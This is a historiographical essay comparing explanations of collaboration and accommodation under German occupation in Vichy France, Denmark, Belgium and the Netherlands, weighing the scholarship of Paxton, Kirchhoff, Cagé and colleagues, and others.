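At Riom in 1942 Vichy put Blum, the former prime minister Édouard Daladier and the army's former commander on trial for leaving France unprepared for war. Vichy was pursuing a domestic grievance, and it risked German anger to do so. Hitler had wanted a trial about who started the war, and was furious to hear a French court discuss why France had not armed faster against him. The defendants pointed out that Pétain himself had been war minister in 1934. The government suspended the trial after German pressure.

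Jacobin's *How France's Vichy Regime Became Hitler's Willing Collaborators* (2020) concludes that Vichy drew on strong reactionary currents in France and was not simply a German transplant. Vichy's measures support this, since the right had wanted several of them for years and did not need German orders to adopt them. But it had been unable to get them through a parliament, so it needed the German victory to enact them.

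### Paxton and the German archives

Robert Paxton's *Vichy France* (1972) made it hard to believe that Vichy had carried out its own programme at home but cooperated with Germany only under duress. French archives for the period were still closed, so Paxton worked largely from German records that the Allies had captured. He found a long series of French proposals, most of which Berlin ignored or answered with demands for money and goods, whereas Vichy's defenders had described a government fending off one German demand after another.

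Late in 1940 Laval and Vichy's senior commanders discussed with German officers how French forces might retake the African colonies that had gone over to de Gaulle. In May 1941 Admiral Darlan, by then head of the government, signed the Paris Protocols, which offered Germany the use of airfields in Syria and of ports at Bizerte and Dakar. He hoped for political concessions in return, including more French control over the occupied zone. Germany used the Syrian airfields but would not make these concessions, and most of the agreement never took effect.

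In Paxton's reading, Hitler wanted to keep France quiet, hold it with few resources and make it pay for the war. Vichy wanted a recognised place in the new Europe, partly because only a settled peace would give it the time and authority to remake France. Collaboration abroad and the National Revolution at home were therefore parts of one policy. A minister who believed in the National Revolution had a reason to keep offering collaboration even after the Montoire meeting had produced almost nothing.

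German records are also biased. French negotiators who wanted prisoners released had good reason to sound eager, and Otto Abetz, the German ambassador in Paris, had built his career on Franco-German understanding and tended to overstate it in his reports. Vichy also did things that an eager satellite would not have done. Its counter-intelligence service arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942, and the authorities executed several dozen of them. These arrests fit Paxton's account better than the idea of a secret resistance, because a government that wants a partnership between states also wants to police its own territory. Darlan's offer went well beyond flattery, since it included French bases for use against France's recent ally. Paxton's book caused an outcry when it appeared in French in 1973 and has since become the standard work.

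### Nationalists on both sides

Paxton's evidence is puzzling because the men making these offers were nationalists who had spent their careers preparing to fight Germany. Kocher and colleagues built their article around this puzzle. They begin with the common scholarly view that nationalism produces resistance to foreign rule. On that view, France should have resisted, because in 1940 it was among the most nationalistic countries in Europe. Its government instead collaborated, although it could have fought on from overseas and later had chances to change sides. Most of the elite supported this policy, and most ordinary citizens put up with it.

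Kocher and colleagues argue that patriotism cannot explain why some French people collaborated and others resisted, because both groups thought of themselves as patriots. They instead attribute the difference to the international situation and domestic political competition. In their account, the right expected Germany to win and used the opportunity to suppress and persecute the left, and this persecution then drove people into resistance.

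The calculation used above for the French cabinet shows how the two factors combine. Resisting is worthwhile only if p, the believed chance of a German victory, is below G / (G + C), where G is the gain if Germany loses and C the loss if it wins. A conservative whom Vichy has put in office would give up that office by resisting, and a German defeat would probably bring the left back, so his C might be 9 and his G only 2. He resists if p is below 0.18. A Socialist schoolteacher whom the same government has dismissed has less to lose and could regain the republic, so her C might be 2 and her G 6. She resists if p is below 0.75. The numbers are invented, but they show how two patriots who both think the war could go either way can end up on opposite sides. Persecution can also backfire, because each dismissal lowers someone's C.

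Joseph Darnand is an extreme example of why nationalism alone cannot explain who collaborated. A decorated veteran of the First World War and a member of the Cagoule, he was fiercely anti-German and won further honours fighting the Germans in 1939–40. Cagé and colleagues report that he seriously discussed joining the Resistance. Instead he followed Pétain, and at Pétain's request took command of the Milice, the paramilitary force that Vichy created in 1943 to hunt Jews and resisters. He then swore personal allegiance to Hitler and joined the Waffen-SS when Germany was plainly losing. On the eve of his execution in 1945, he wrote to de Gaulle that his men's only mistake had been to remain faithful to a great soldier.

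The inference is valid, but it only rules out nationalism as an explanation of which side people took. Nationalism could still affect when they acted, if the same feeling led to different conduct once Germany took more from France. "Nationalist" is also a loose term. *Comparative Perspectives on Patriotism under Occupation in the Second World War*, a paper given to the American Historical Association, stresses how much ideas of what was patriotic changed and diverged under occupation. If the term covers both Darnand and a Communist railwayman, it could explain little about their conduct to begin with.

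Some conservatives resisted. De Gaulle was a Catholic officer from a monarchist family, and Honoré d'Estienne d'Orves, a royalist naval officer, ran an early spy network until the Germans arrested him in January 1941 and shot him that August. Such men had little sympathy for the Popular Front, so hostility to the left cannot have been enough to produce collaboration. De Gaulle and Weygand differed in their forecasts of the war, which fits Kocher and colleagues' argument that domestic rivalry produced collaboration only among people who thought Germany would win. The explanation based on domestic rivalry therefore depends on the one based on expectations of German victory.

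### The regiments of Verdun

It is hard to tell from cases like Darnand's whether loyalty to Pétain led people to collaborate or whether people already inclined to collaborate admired Pétain. In their 2020 working paper *Heroes and Villains*, the economists Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues tried to separate the two using an accident of the First World War, the order in which French regiments passed through the Battle of Verdun.

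The battle lasted from February to December 1916 and killed about 305,000 soldiers on both sides. Pétain took command on 26 February, after the Germans had surprised the French, and left on 1 May, when his superiors promoted him to remove him from the command. To spare the infantry, he introduced a rotation called the *noria*, after a waterwheel with buckets. A regiment spent a few days at the front, went to the rear to rest, and later returned. By the end of April, 53 percent of the French line regiments had served at Verdun under him. The rest served there after he left or not at all.

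In 1914 each regiment had drawn its men from one recruiting district, so the researchers could link almost all of France's 34,947 municipalities to one or more regiments. They then compared towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun with other towns, using a French intelligence file from the end of the Second World War that lists 95,314 people as active collaborators. Towns linked to Pétain's Verdun regiments had about 7 percent more listed collaborators per inhabitant. The difference appeared for fascist parties, German military units, paramilitary forces and economic collaboration.

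The claim is that, as far as the regiments' home towns were concerned, it was close to random which regiments went to Verdun in April and which in June. The army had designed its line regiments to be interchangeable. Joffre, the commander-in-chief, selected them with possible German attacks elsewhere and the coming offensive on the Somme in mind, and Pétain had no say. Pétain got the command because he happened to be free. None of this depended on how the towns voted, so a later political difference between the two groups of towns could reasonably be due to Verdun.

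If that is right, the towns should have looked alike before 1916, and on the whole they did. Their votes in the 1914 election were similar. The online appendix to *Heroes and Villains* shows a poorer match across France as a whole, where Pétain's towns had more industrial workers in 1872 and a climate more than a degree colder. Those gaps shrink and are no longer statistically significant when towns are compared within the same department, the French administrative district, as they are for the study's main result. A few small differences remain, for instance in the number of schools, but chance alone would produce some when dozens of characteristics are checked.

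Further comparisons suggest that Pétain's presence mattered, not only the horror of the battle. Towns whose regiments fought at Verdun after he had left did not have more collaborators, and losses under his command were no heavier than under his successors. The 2023 summary by Cagé and colleagues also compares 23,566 people on the list by age. Among men old enough to have fought in the line infantry, service under Pétain at Verdun is associated with 5.7 percent more collaborators, and earlier service under him with 2.2 percent more. Among people who had not been in the line infantry, the effect appeared only in the Verdun towns, where it was 7.2 percent. Those towns also produced 8.45 percent fewer civilian resisters.

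The study found that towns that had voted alike in 1914 diverged politically between the wars, as those whose men had served under Pétain at Verdun moved to the right. In the week after Pétain's 1936 interview, the Socialist vote in those towns fell by about 7 percent relative to other towns, mostly to the benefit of a conservative party. Some of the division that later appeared as collaboration was therefore visible in voting four years before the Germans arrived.

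### How much a 7 percent difference shows

The file lists roughly two people per thousand inhabitants, so 7 percent more is about one additional name for every 7,000 people. This difference leaves nearly all collaboration unexplained, since towns without a Verdun connection had plenty of collaborators too. The study also cannot measure how Pétain's prestige affected the country as a whole, because it only compares some towns with others, and every town heard his broadcasts. The economists note that his total influence could have been much larger than 7 percent.

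The estimate is also fairly imprecise. When the researchers account for likely similarities between neighbouring towns, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to about 13 percent.

The published article, *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023), keeps the headline figure, but other details changed between versions. A May 2020 draft with the same title had 97,242 names, the December working paper has 95,314, and a later map plots the 85,389 who could be placed within France's 1914 borders. The share of municipalities linked to Pétain at Verdun rose from 50 to 57 percent. The working paper gave a range of 7 to 10 percent for the effect on collaboration, and the article gives 7 to 9. The working paper's abstract reported that the effect on voting lasted after 1945. The published abstract omits this and stresses that towns diverged most after Pétain openly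 took up authoritarian views.

French historians had attacked the study before it appeared in print. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) set out both sides in a blog post, *Heroes and villains*. One objection is that by 1916 the regiments were no longer local. Of the young infantrymen recruited at Châteauroux who died before the end of that year, only 10 percent were serving in the town's own regiment. The economists replied that such mixing blurs the comparison and so makes their estimate too low. Gelman agrees that this is true on average if the mixing was unrelated to later politics, but adds that other regional differences can more easily hide a weaker signal.

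The historians also object to the list, whose origin is unclear. It attributes 9,403 names to the French Popular Party, which had an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members. If so many names are missing, a 7 percent difference between towns could come from how the list was compiled. Gelman thought this a serious problem because the article reports an average of only 2.42 listed people per municipality. The article also puts the effect at 0.6 of a person, which is about 25 percent of that average and does not obviously fit with the 7 percent figure.

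In the appendix, the researchers again find a difference of about 6 or 7 percent using American intelligence files and a separate list of volunteers for the eastern front. When they compare only towns on either side of a boundary between recruiting districts, the difference is about 10 percent. Several lists are unlikely to have the same gaps in the same places, so an effect of some size seems more likely than not. But the sociologist David Weakliem, whom Gelman quotes, found weak evidence at best.

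Even if the result were secure, it would only partly support the view that collaborators used the occupation against domestic opponents. It suggests that loyalty to a man, and the company of others who shared it, could lead conservative voters to serve in German uniform even if hatred of the left was not their main motive.

### Small parties and former socialists

The people on the intelligence file were unusual. The French Popular Party was among the largest collaborationist parties, but even by the higher estimate of its membership, only one person in 800 belonged to it, in a country of about 40 million. Far more people joined the official veterans' legion, which Vichy set up in August 1940 and which had over a million members at its height. Most of them joined out of devotion to Pétain, and many disliked the Germans. Most French adults joined nothing at all. According to a New York Review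 of Books review of his study of early resistance in the Vichy zone, H. R. Kedward saw trusting Pétain and waiting to see as simple ways of avoiding a complicated situation. The view that collaborators used the occupation against domestic opponents does little to explain people who obeyed for that reason, since they were not pursuing a feud with Blum.

The view also does not easily explain collaborators from the left, some of whom were prominent. Jacques Doriot, who founded the French Popular Party, had been the Communist mayor of the Paris suburb of Saint-Denis. Marcel Déat, who led a rival party, was a former Socialist deputy who had asked in 1939 why the French should die for Danzig. René Belin, who became minister of labour in July 1940, came from the leadership of the largest trade union confederation, which he then dissolved.

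One reply is that these men had domestic enemies too. The Communist Party had expelled Doriot in 1934, and he spent the rest of his life fighting it, while Belin had long opposed the Communists in his own union. This reply is correct and improves the account, since the division that mattered most to them was between Communists and everyone else. But nearly every politician has a domestic opponent, so the explanation can be made to fit almost any collaborator. Déat's pacifism was a motive in its own right, and so was money, as it was for many volunteers elsewhere in Europe.

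This view best explains the conduct of the French ministers and senior officials who wrote the laws of 1940, and it is much weaker outside France. Denmark had no vengeful opposition waiting for a German victory. Its Social Democratic prime minister responded to the invasion by bringing the main opposition parties into his cabinet, and this national unity government also cooperated with the Germans.

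## The view that cooperation protected the population: Denmark and Belgium

The Danish ministers who accepted the occupation argued that staying in office and complying in part was a lesser evil than refusing. The third explanation of accommodation holds that avoiding a worse outcome was their real motive, and its defenders usually add that the policy worked. The two claims need separate evidence, because a minister could want to protect people and fail, or could succeed while mainly looking after his party.

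### Why Denmark accepted within hours

Denmark's standing army had only 6,263 men in early February 1940, with cuts still under way, according to Holbraad's *Danish Reactions to German Occupation* (2017). The governing Social Democrats and Radical Liberals, in coalition since 1929, thought that a larger army could not stop Germany and might provoke it. In February, Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, confirmed that Britain could not help a country so close to Germany.

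On 9 April Germany claimed to have come only to prevent a British attack, and promised to respect Denmark's territory and political independence. It threatened to bomb Copenhagen, which had practically no air defences, if the Danes fought on. King Christian X, the leading ministers and the service chiefs ended the fighting that morning, although General Prior, who spoke for the army, disagreed about the timing. The foreign minister, Peter Munch, protested against the breach of Danish neutrality. Aarhus University quotes the government as agreeing "under protest" to run the country under occupation.

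In return, Denmark kept its king, parliament and cabinet. Danish police and courts continued to arrest and try suspects. The army and navy survived in reduced form, and ministers wanted them partly in case Danish Nazis attempted a coup. Germany also left the 1920 border unchanged, which disappointed the German minority in North Schleswig. Danish officials came to call this a "peaceful occupation", a label that Østergård, in *Swords, Shields or Collaborators?*, considers self-contradictory. The label was still useful, because Denmark officially remained a sovereign state and so the two foreign ministries settled most disputes by negotiation, instead of German officials simply giving orders to Danish ones.

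The Danish historian Hans Branner argued in 1987 that, if the cabinet's aim was the survival of the population and the state, it could not have made a better decision that morning, even with more time and information. The Conservatives and Liberals thought the cabinet lacked a choice only because it had disarmed the country. Both points can be true, but the Dutch, with a larger army, held out only four days, so Danish rearmament would probably have changed the length of the campaign more than its result.

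The "something worse" ministers feared was direct German rule or a government of Danish Nazis. The Nazi party had won only 1.8 percent of the vote in 1939, and most Danes saw its leader, a doctor called Frits Clausen, as a comic figure. But several senior German officials favoured putting the party in power. In October 1940, while German authorities were debating the idea, a delegation from the German foreign ministry came to Copenhagen to meet Clausen. Early in 1942 Hitler said he wanted Clausen to replace the king eventually. Politicians did not invent this danger after the war, although at the time they could only guess how serious it was.

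### What the policy cost

In July 1940 Erik Scavenius replaced Munch as foreign minister, a post he had held during the First World War. He thought that geography made Denmark dependent on whichever power controlled northern Germany, and that showing willingness early was safer than stalling a confident victor. In his declaration of 8 July he said that the German victories had struck the world with "surprise and admiration", and that Denmark would find its place in active cooperation with Germany. He also expressed trust that the Danes would keep their independence. Many Danes found the tone humiliating. Scavenius was not a Nazi, but like Laval he based his policy on the expectation that Germany would win.

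Within weeks German officials proposed a customs and monetary union. Scavenius wanted to negotiate, but most of his colleagues, the king and the main trade organisations opposed him. Some German business interests also disliked the plan, so the talks failed. John Christmas Møller, the Conservative trade minister, had staked his post on the outcome. He accepted that Denmark must sometimes give way to force but opposed signing away its independence voluntarily.

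Other demands were harder to refuse because the immediate alternative looked worse. Germany announced that it would build airfields in Jutland, using either German workers or conscripted Danes. The Danish government persuaded Danish contractors to take the work instead. This kept large numbers of German labourers out of the country and gave jobs to Danes in a year when unemployment reached 36 percent. But Danish firms were now building bases for the German air force, and Denmark paid for them because Germany charged the cost to an account at the Danish National Bank.

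The gravest concession followed the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany demanded the arrest of leading communists, and Danish police interned them throughout the country. On 22 August parliament passed a law that banned communist organisations and let the authorities detain people who might engage in communist activity. Eigil Thune Jacobsen, a former police chief, prepared the law as minister of justice. He wanted above all to keep the administration of justice in Danish hands, because the Germans would impose harsher measures if they took it over. According to Holbraad, the historian Niels Wium Olesen counts the internments among the cases in which a democratic system did Nazi Germany's dirty work.

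Thune Jacobsen's reasoning held for two years. When the Germans took over the internment camp in August 1943, many of the communists were still inside, and in October the Germans deported about 150 of them to the Stutthof concentration camp. The Danish state had interned the communists to protect its own jurisdiction, but once it lost that jurisdiction, their internment made them easy for the Germans to find.

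In November 1941 Germany told Denmark, at very short notice, to join the Anti-Comintern Pact, an agreement against international communism that Germany had first made with Japan. Most ministers objected, but under growing pressure they agreed to sign with reservations, which Scavenius then struggled to uphold in Berlin. A few hundred students demonstrated against him in Copenhagen. Although Denmark still called itself a non-belligerent, its government had by then also let Danish officers take leave to join Frikorps Danmark, a volunteer unit attached to the SS that later fought on the eastern front.

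### How Germany and the Danish politicians depended on each other

The Danes could bargain because Germany could get what it wanted from Denmark with less effort if they cooperated. Germany needed Danish territory to reach Norway and to close the Baltic to its enemies, and it wanted to hold that territory with few men. It also wanted Danish food, although historians disagree about how much the deliveries mattered. Both the food deliveries and public order depended on Danish farmers and officials carrying on much as before.

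Werner Best, the senior SS official who became Germany's representative in Copenhagen in November 1942, had staked his career on ruling Denmark through its own government, so he had a personal interest in keeping it in office. The military commander, General Hermann von Hanneken, preferred harsher methods. If the cabinet resigned, Best would lose that argument and Germany would have to find people to run the country.

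Danish politicians could therefore threaten to resign, and they did so over the demands they were least willing to accept. Early in 1943 Best reported to Berlin that Scavenius and his whole cabinet would resign if Germany demanded measures against the Jews. Germany did not insist on any such measures while that government lasted.

The threat had limits, because carrying it out would hurt the Danes too. In the autumn of 1942 the king answered Hitler's birthday telegram with a curt acknowledgement. Hitler, already annoyed by reports of hostility in Denmark, was furious, and the German foreign minister demanded a new government that included Nazi sympathisers. Berlin considered the prime minister, the Social Democrat Vilhelm Buhl, obstructive, even though he had just broadcast an appeal to the public to help fight sabotage. Scavenius refused to take Nazi sympathisers. To avoid a break, the Germans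 dropped that demand and the Danish politicians gave up Buhl, and Scavenius became prime minister himself.

### The election of March 1943 and the end of the government

The Danish constitution required a general election by April 1943. Best persuaded Berlin to allow it, on condition that the parties campaigned with restraint, did not criticise Germany and gave some protection to the German minority. Turnout on 23 March was 89.5 percent, the highest Denmark had recorded. The coalition parties won about 95 percent of the vote. The Danish Nazis won 2.1 percent and three seats, the same number of seats as in 1939.

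The election result is better evidence of what Danes thought of Clausen than of their views on Scavenius, although supporters of cooperation took it as a mandate. The party leaders had kept their distance from Scavenius during the campaign and talked mostly about democracy and national solidarity. The communists, among the policy's fiercest opponents, could not stand for election. For most voters, a vote for any of the old parties was also a vote against the Nazis. German money for Clausen's party stopped soon afterwards. The policy had thus helped to remove one of the dangers that first justified it, which weakened ministers' case for further concessions.

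Five months later the government had fallen, after strikes and sabotage spread through provincial towns such as Odense, Esbjerg and Aalborg in the summer of 1943. Germany was losing ground in Russia and the Mediterranean, and resistance was growing elsewhere in Europe. The historian Hans Kirchhoff, whose three-volume study of the revolt appeared in 1979, traced the strikes to individual activists on the factory floor. Other workers joined them because they hated the Germans and increasingly believed that Germany would lose. Kirchhoff also found that German troops had mostly held back in street clashes, and that the crowds took this for weakness. Ministers, employers and trade union leaders tried to stop the unrest.

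On 28 August Best delivered an ultimatum requiring the government to declare a state of emergency, ban strikes and gatherings of more than five people, impose a curfew, accept German participation in censorship, set up special courts and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. Buhl, by now the unofficial leader of the parliamentary committee that supervised the cabinet, was the first politician to speak against it. The government answered that it would do what was needed to keep order, but that these measures would make order impossible. That night German forces attacked the Danish barracks. The navy sank most of its ships and sailed a few to Sweden. Von Hanneken proclaimed a state of emergency on 29 August, and the cabinet met for the last time to offer the king its resignation.

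The politicians later presented this as the moment when they joined the nation's resistance. Kirchhoff concluded that they had regretted the break, and had refused largely because they feared losing the workers to the communists. They also allowed cooperation to continue more quietly, with the senior civil servant in each ministry staying on to run the ministry without a minister. Nils Svenningsen, the head of the foreign ministry, kept negotiating with Best until the end of the war. This gave less protection than before. In September 1944 the Germans arrested nearly 2,000 Danish policemen and sent them to concentration camps.

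### The escape of the Danish Jews

On 8 September 1943, ten days after the government fell, Best proposed to Berlin that Germany deport the Danish Jews while the state of emergency lasted. Georg Duckwitz, a shipping expert at the German legation, told Social Democratic leaders the date of the planned arrests, and they warned the Jewish community. When German police went from door to door on the night of 1 October, most of the Jews they were looking for had left home. Over the following weeks Danes hid them and took them to the coast, and fishermen carried them to Sweden, some of them charging a high price. About 7,000 Jews escaped. The Germans caught fewer than 500 and deported them to Theresienstadt, where most survived.

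Defenders of cooperation argue that it made the rescue of Danish Jews possible. The raid came less than five weeks after the government ended. Before that, Danish Jews had lived for more than three years under Danish law, without a yellow star or a register of their property. Østergård argues that cooperation delayed the deportation until people in Denmark and elsewhere were readier to resist, and that a raid in November 1942, when the Germans rounded up Jews in Norway, would probably have ended very differently.

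Critics reply that the rescuers were private citizens who broke the occupier's rules after official cooperation had failed. The rescue also depended on neutral Sweden being an hour or less away by small boat, and on the German army having little interest in chasing the refugees, since it wanted Denmark to stay calm. Østergård stresses both conditions and adds that hiding people for years in the Netherlands was far harder than getting them across the sound to Sweden.

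The two arguments are compatible. The delay would have helped much less without Sweden, and Sweden would have been less help to people whom the police had already registered and interned, as the communists' fate suggests. It is fair to credit cooperation with the delay, but harder to credit it with the rescue, which no minister had planned for in 1940.

### The Belgian bargain over production

In Belgium the cabinet had left and the king was a German prisoner, so bankers and industrialists made the main economic bargain. Their leader, Alexandre Galopin, was governor of the Société Générale, a holding company that controlled much of Belgian industry. German officials called him the uncrowned king of Belgium. He headed an informal committee that had no legal mandate to make policy and no power to enforce it, but firms followed its policies because its members ran so much of the economy.

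Under what became known as the Galopin doctrine, Belgian factories would work and sell to Germany but would not make arms. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume of papers from a congress on military history, gives the two official reasons. Belgium could not feed itself, and the foreign relief that had kept it alive in the First World War was no longer available, so it had to earn food from Germany. The Germans had also deported Belgian workers in 1916, and Galopin expected them to do so again if the factories stood idle. The volume treats these reasons as at least partly sincere, but says that Galopin also wanted to bring the economy through the war without much damage or any fundamental change to its structure. This was clearly in his interest, since he was a banker whose company owned the mines and steelworks.

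From the start, the committee's limit on arms covered only weapons and ammunition in the strict sense, so Belgian firms could still supply coal, steel and railway equipment. German arms factories could use Belgian steel as easily as German steel, and every order that Belgium filled freed German capacity for something else. The limit let factory owners say truthfully that they had not made shells, but it did much less to keep Belgian industry out of the German war effort.

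The expected benefits were also unreliable. Belgium tried and failed to obtain American relief through Herbert Hoover, who had organised the aid of the First World War. In the spring of 1941 it sent a trade delegation to Moscow, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union before any grain arrived. For the rest of the war Belgium's imported grain came through a German system that starved occupied eastern Europe to feed other people. The Germans would presumably have plundered Ukraine whatever Galopin did, but exchanging Belgian goods for bread is harder to defend if the grain was taken from people who were starving.

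By 1 April 1941 the committee's members had enough doubts about the doctrine to meet and reconsider it (Luyten, 2019). Most Belgian industry kept producing until the liberation in September 1944. In October 1942 Germany began conscripting Belgians to work in Germany, which full employment at home was supposed to prevent. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that the deportations came two years later than they might have, and that Belgians would have been hungrier without the trade. These claims can't be tested within Belgium, because nearly all of its industry followed the same policy.

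Some of the scholars in the later debate had taken part in the events themselves, which is an unusual weakness. In the 1970s the American historian John Gillingham published a critical book on Belgian business under the occupation. According to Luyten, one of the people who joined the discussion that followed had advised the Société Générale during the war and attended the meeting of April 1941. Another was the lawyer Fernand Collin, the committee's last surviving member. Both knew things that no archive recorded, but they were also defending their own conduct.

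### How lesser evils add up

Danish ministers and Belgian bankers both faced a series of demands that could each seem worth accepting but together do too much harm. Suppose a cabinet expects a break with Germany to do the country 10 units of harm and each German demand to do 2. It accepts the first demand because 2 is less than 10, and it accepts the sixth for the same reason, since refusing would not undo the first five. By then the country has suffered 12 units of harm, more than if the cabinet had refused at the start, even though it chose the lesser evil each time. Christmas Møller warned of this slippery slope in 1940.

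A cabinet that foresees the problem can decide in advance what it will never accept. The occupier must also believe that the cabinet will refuse, or he has no reason to moderate his demands. Danish ministers seem to have had such a limit on measures against the Jews, but they had none that protected the communists, whom most of them disliked.

The best reply for the defence is that a break does less harm later in the war, because fewer years of direct German rule would follow. To use invented figures, if direct rule does 2 units of harm a year, a minister who expects five more years of war in 1940 would expect a break to do 10 units of harm, while one who expects two more years in 1943 would expect 4. A demand that does 5 units of harm is then worth accepting in 1940 but not in 1943. This fits the Danish case, in which the same parties that had accepted so much refused an ultimatum once Germany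 was losing. The lesser-evil argument therefore depends heavily on the expected outcome of the war, since a minister who thinks that Germany has won for good sees no end to direct rule and can justify almost any concession that postpones it.

The lesser-evil calculation includes only harm to the people the government is trying to protect, so a policy that reduced harm to one country could still increase it overall. Much of the harm done to keep Danish courts independent fell on communists held in a Danish camp, and Allied soldiers faced an enemy that Danish farms and Belgian steelworks helped to supply.

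### "Negotiation", "cooperation" or "collaboration"

Danes have argued about what to call the policy since the occupation. Foreign ministry officials called it a policy of negotiation, the term the political elite preferred, according to *Initial Choices and Conditions*. Politicians used "cooperation" for the coalition among their own parties. The illegal press turned the word into an accusation by applying it to dealings with the Germans, and most historians later adopted the term. Henrik Nissen returned to "negotiation" in a 1973 study of the first year, arguing that neither side yet knew in 1940 what the relationship would become and not wanting to judge ministers by the standards of 1945.

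In 1979 Kirchhoff chose the harsher word, "collaboration", which caused such offence because in Danish it usually means actively furthering the enemy's cause. He softened his view in 2001. Østergård settles on "accommodation" as a compromise but calls "collaboration" the policy's correct European name. He is right by Hoffmann's definition, under which the Danish policy was state collaboration. But that label puts Scavenius in the same category as Laval and leaves open whether either was justified. "Negotiation" describes the meetings accurately but leaves out what the Danes agreed to in them.

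The choice of word mattered because most Danes accepted the story after the war that the politicians had been the nation's shield and the resistance its sword. Jørgen Hæstrup, a former resister who became the leading historian of the movement, developed this view in his scholarship. Kirchhoff's research made it hard to defend, at least for 1943. Four days after the government fell, the Social Democratic party sent its representatives a circular that called the resistance a "coalition of chauvinists and Communists", which suggests that the party did not see the resistance as a partner in defending the country.

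The dispute became a public quarrel on 29 August 2003, when the prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, told naval cadets that the policy of cooperation had been a political and moral failure. He argued that Hitler would probably have won if everyone had reasoned like the Danish politicians, and that even in 1940 it was naive to expect him to treat a small democracy kindly after a victory. He credited the resisters with saving the country's honour and putting it on the right side. Rasmussen was also defending Denmark's part in the invasion of Iraq at the time, so it was useful to him to argue that staying out of wars could be shameful.

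The resisters improved Denmark's standing. Britain and the United States treated it in practice as an ally from June 1944, and in 1945 it was invited to the conference that founded the United Nations. The resisters did this with modest military means. The historian Aage Trommer found from state railway records that sabotage had hardly ever delayed German troops enough to matter. The sabotage mattered politically because it let the Allies distinguish Danes from their government. The historian Henning Poulsen remarked that Denmark had got "a resistance movement at half price" and become an Allied power without entering the war.

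Kirchhoff, who had done more than anyone to expose the politicians, replied that Fogh Rasmussen had ignored the risk of a Nazi coup, and that people responsible for millions of lives had no real alternative in the first years. He still thought the policy had outlived its purpose by 1943, which seems the fairest judgement of the timing. Fogh Rasmussen's point about everyone reasoning alike is a good argument against France in June 1940, because the French fleet and empire could have affected the war. Denmark had almost nothing that could have changed the result in spring 1940. The argument applies better to Denmark's later years under occupation, when its exports and labour were helping Germany to fight on.

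Bo Lidegaard, a historian who worked closely with Fogh Rasmussen but disagreed with him, made the strongest case for the politicians in 2005. He argued that they were defending democracy at home against both Nazis and communists, and that they kept its institutions alive until August 1943, when the concessions threatened to make them meaningless. He added that cooperation would have been a disaster if resistance had not complemented it. The parties, unions and courts did survive, and Denmark held a free election in October 1945. But Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands also returned to parliamentary government, although their parliaments had not functioned under the occupation and their cabinets had spent the war in London. Danish democracy probably did not need Scavenius to survive the war. The more persuasive defence is that Danes lived under their own laws until August 1943, though this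 defence does not cover the interned communists.

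## The view that officials kept the state running: the Netherlands

The fourth explanation of accommodation is that officials can do a great deal for an occupier by doing their ordinary jobs well, without having chosen to help him. Dutch ministers left for London in May 1940, and government offices reopened after the capitulation. Most of the people who kept the occupied Netherlands running never decided to bargain with the Germans, whereas Danish ministers and Belgian bankers did and could explain what they hoped to get in return.

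### The instructions of 1937

In 1937 the Dutch cabinet drew up the Aanwijzingen, or directions, for civil servants under enemy occupation, as part of the plan that also sent the queen and cabinet abroad. Officials were to stay at their posts and keep the administration working "in the interests of the population". *Initial Choices and Conditions* treats that phrase, which the cabinet had italicized, as a condition that officials should stay only while this did the population more good than harm, and had to judge for themselves when it no longer did.

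The Leiden law professor T. Koopmans (1969), in *Bureaucratisch gedrag in een ministerloos tijdperk (1940-1942)*, describes the rest of the 1937 instructions as a Dutch adaptation of the Hague regulations on land warfare. They set some definite limits. Railway staff were not to carry enemy troops or munitions, and the cabinet counted digging trenches as war work that an occupier could not demand. There was no rule about trains carrying Dutch Jews to a camp, a possibility nobody had imagined in 1937.

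Few officials paid attention to these limits. Koopmans drew on the postwar hearings of a parliamentary commission, where several senior officials testified that too few copies of the directions, the Aanwijzingen, had been distributed. Some who knew the directions thought them useless. The secretaries-general, the top civil servants of the ministries, never discussed them as a group, and one learned only in 1943 that they were still in force. When officials debated whether Dutchmen could work on German airfields, the foreign ministry's legal expert accepted the German view that the Hague rules did not cover preparations for military operations. The directions had rejected that view, but nobody mentioned them.

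The cabinet in London did not remind them either. It sent officials no direct instructions in the first years, although a route through Switzerland was open. The prime minister thought they should learn the essentials from the Dutch radio broadcasts from London. In 1943 the cabinet finally approved a commentary, written by three Dutchmen in the occupied country, which required officials to refuse any measure that helped the German war effort. Officials in The Hague found this rather theoretical, since by then almost every measure helped the war effort or might eventually do so.

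Even a well-informed official would have found the 1937 test hard to apply. He had to weigh the good and harm done by a whole administration while seeing only his own files, and be willing to conclude that his own work had become harmful.

### Governing without ministers

The secretaries-general had met as a college since 1902, mostly to advise the cabinet on the ministries' internal administration. For example, *Inventaris van het archief van het College van Secretarissen-Generaal, 1901-1944* (Bervoets, 2014) lists a 1920 file of complaints about officials making tea in their rooms. From 24 May 1940 the members stood in for the absent ministers, and the college more or less took the place of the cabinet.

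Five days later Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian lawyer who had helped Hitler annex Austria, took over as Reich Commissioner. He meant to supervise the Dutch administration with a fairly small German staff, so he depended on Dutch officials being willing to cooperate, as the German history educator Ingolf Seidel points out. On 21 June he authorised the secretaries-general to take the measures needed for public order and public life, in wording that followed the Hague regulations. They could issue binding rules once the Germans had approved the drafts. Seyss-Inquart also issued his own ordinances, and he and Berlin kept the most important decisions for themselves.

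In practice the Dutch and German administrations worked closely together. According to van Setten's research, reported in NL Times (2023), each ministry had several dozen German supervisors and could do nothing without their initials. Most of these supervisors were capable professionals who liked their posting, especially as the bombing of Germany got worse. Together with their Dutch colleagues, they kept out pushy and incompetent members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party.

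The secretaries-general stayed in their posts partly to keep the NSB out of public office, which was one of their main reasons, and for a while they succeeded. But like the Danish lesser-evil argument, this reasoning did not include a point at which they should leave.

The secretaries-general did not agree on whose authority they were exercising. Koopmans found one who believed he still acted for his minister in London and another who thought Dutch officials had temporarily become German ones. A third accepted that he served both the occupier and the Netherlands, but did not regard the government in London as "the Netherlands". Koopmans found no sign that they had discussed the question.

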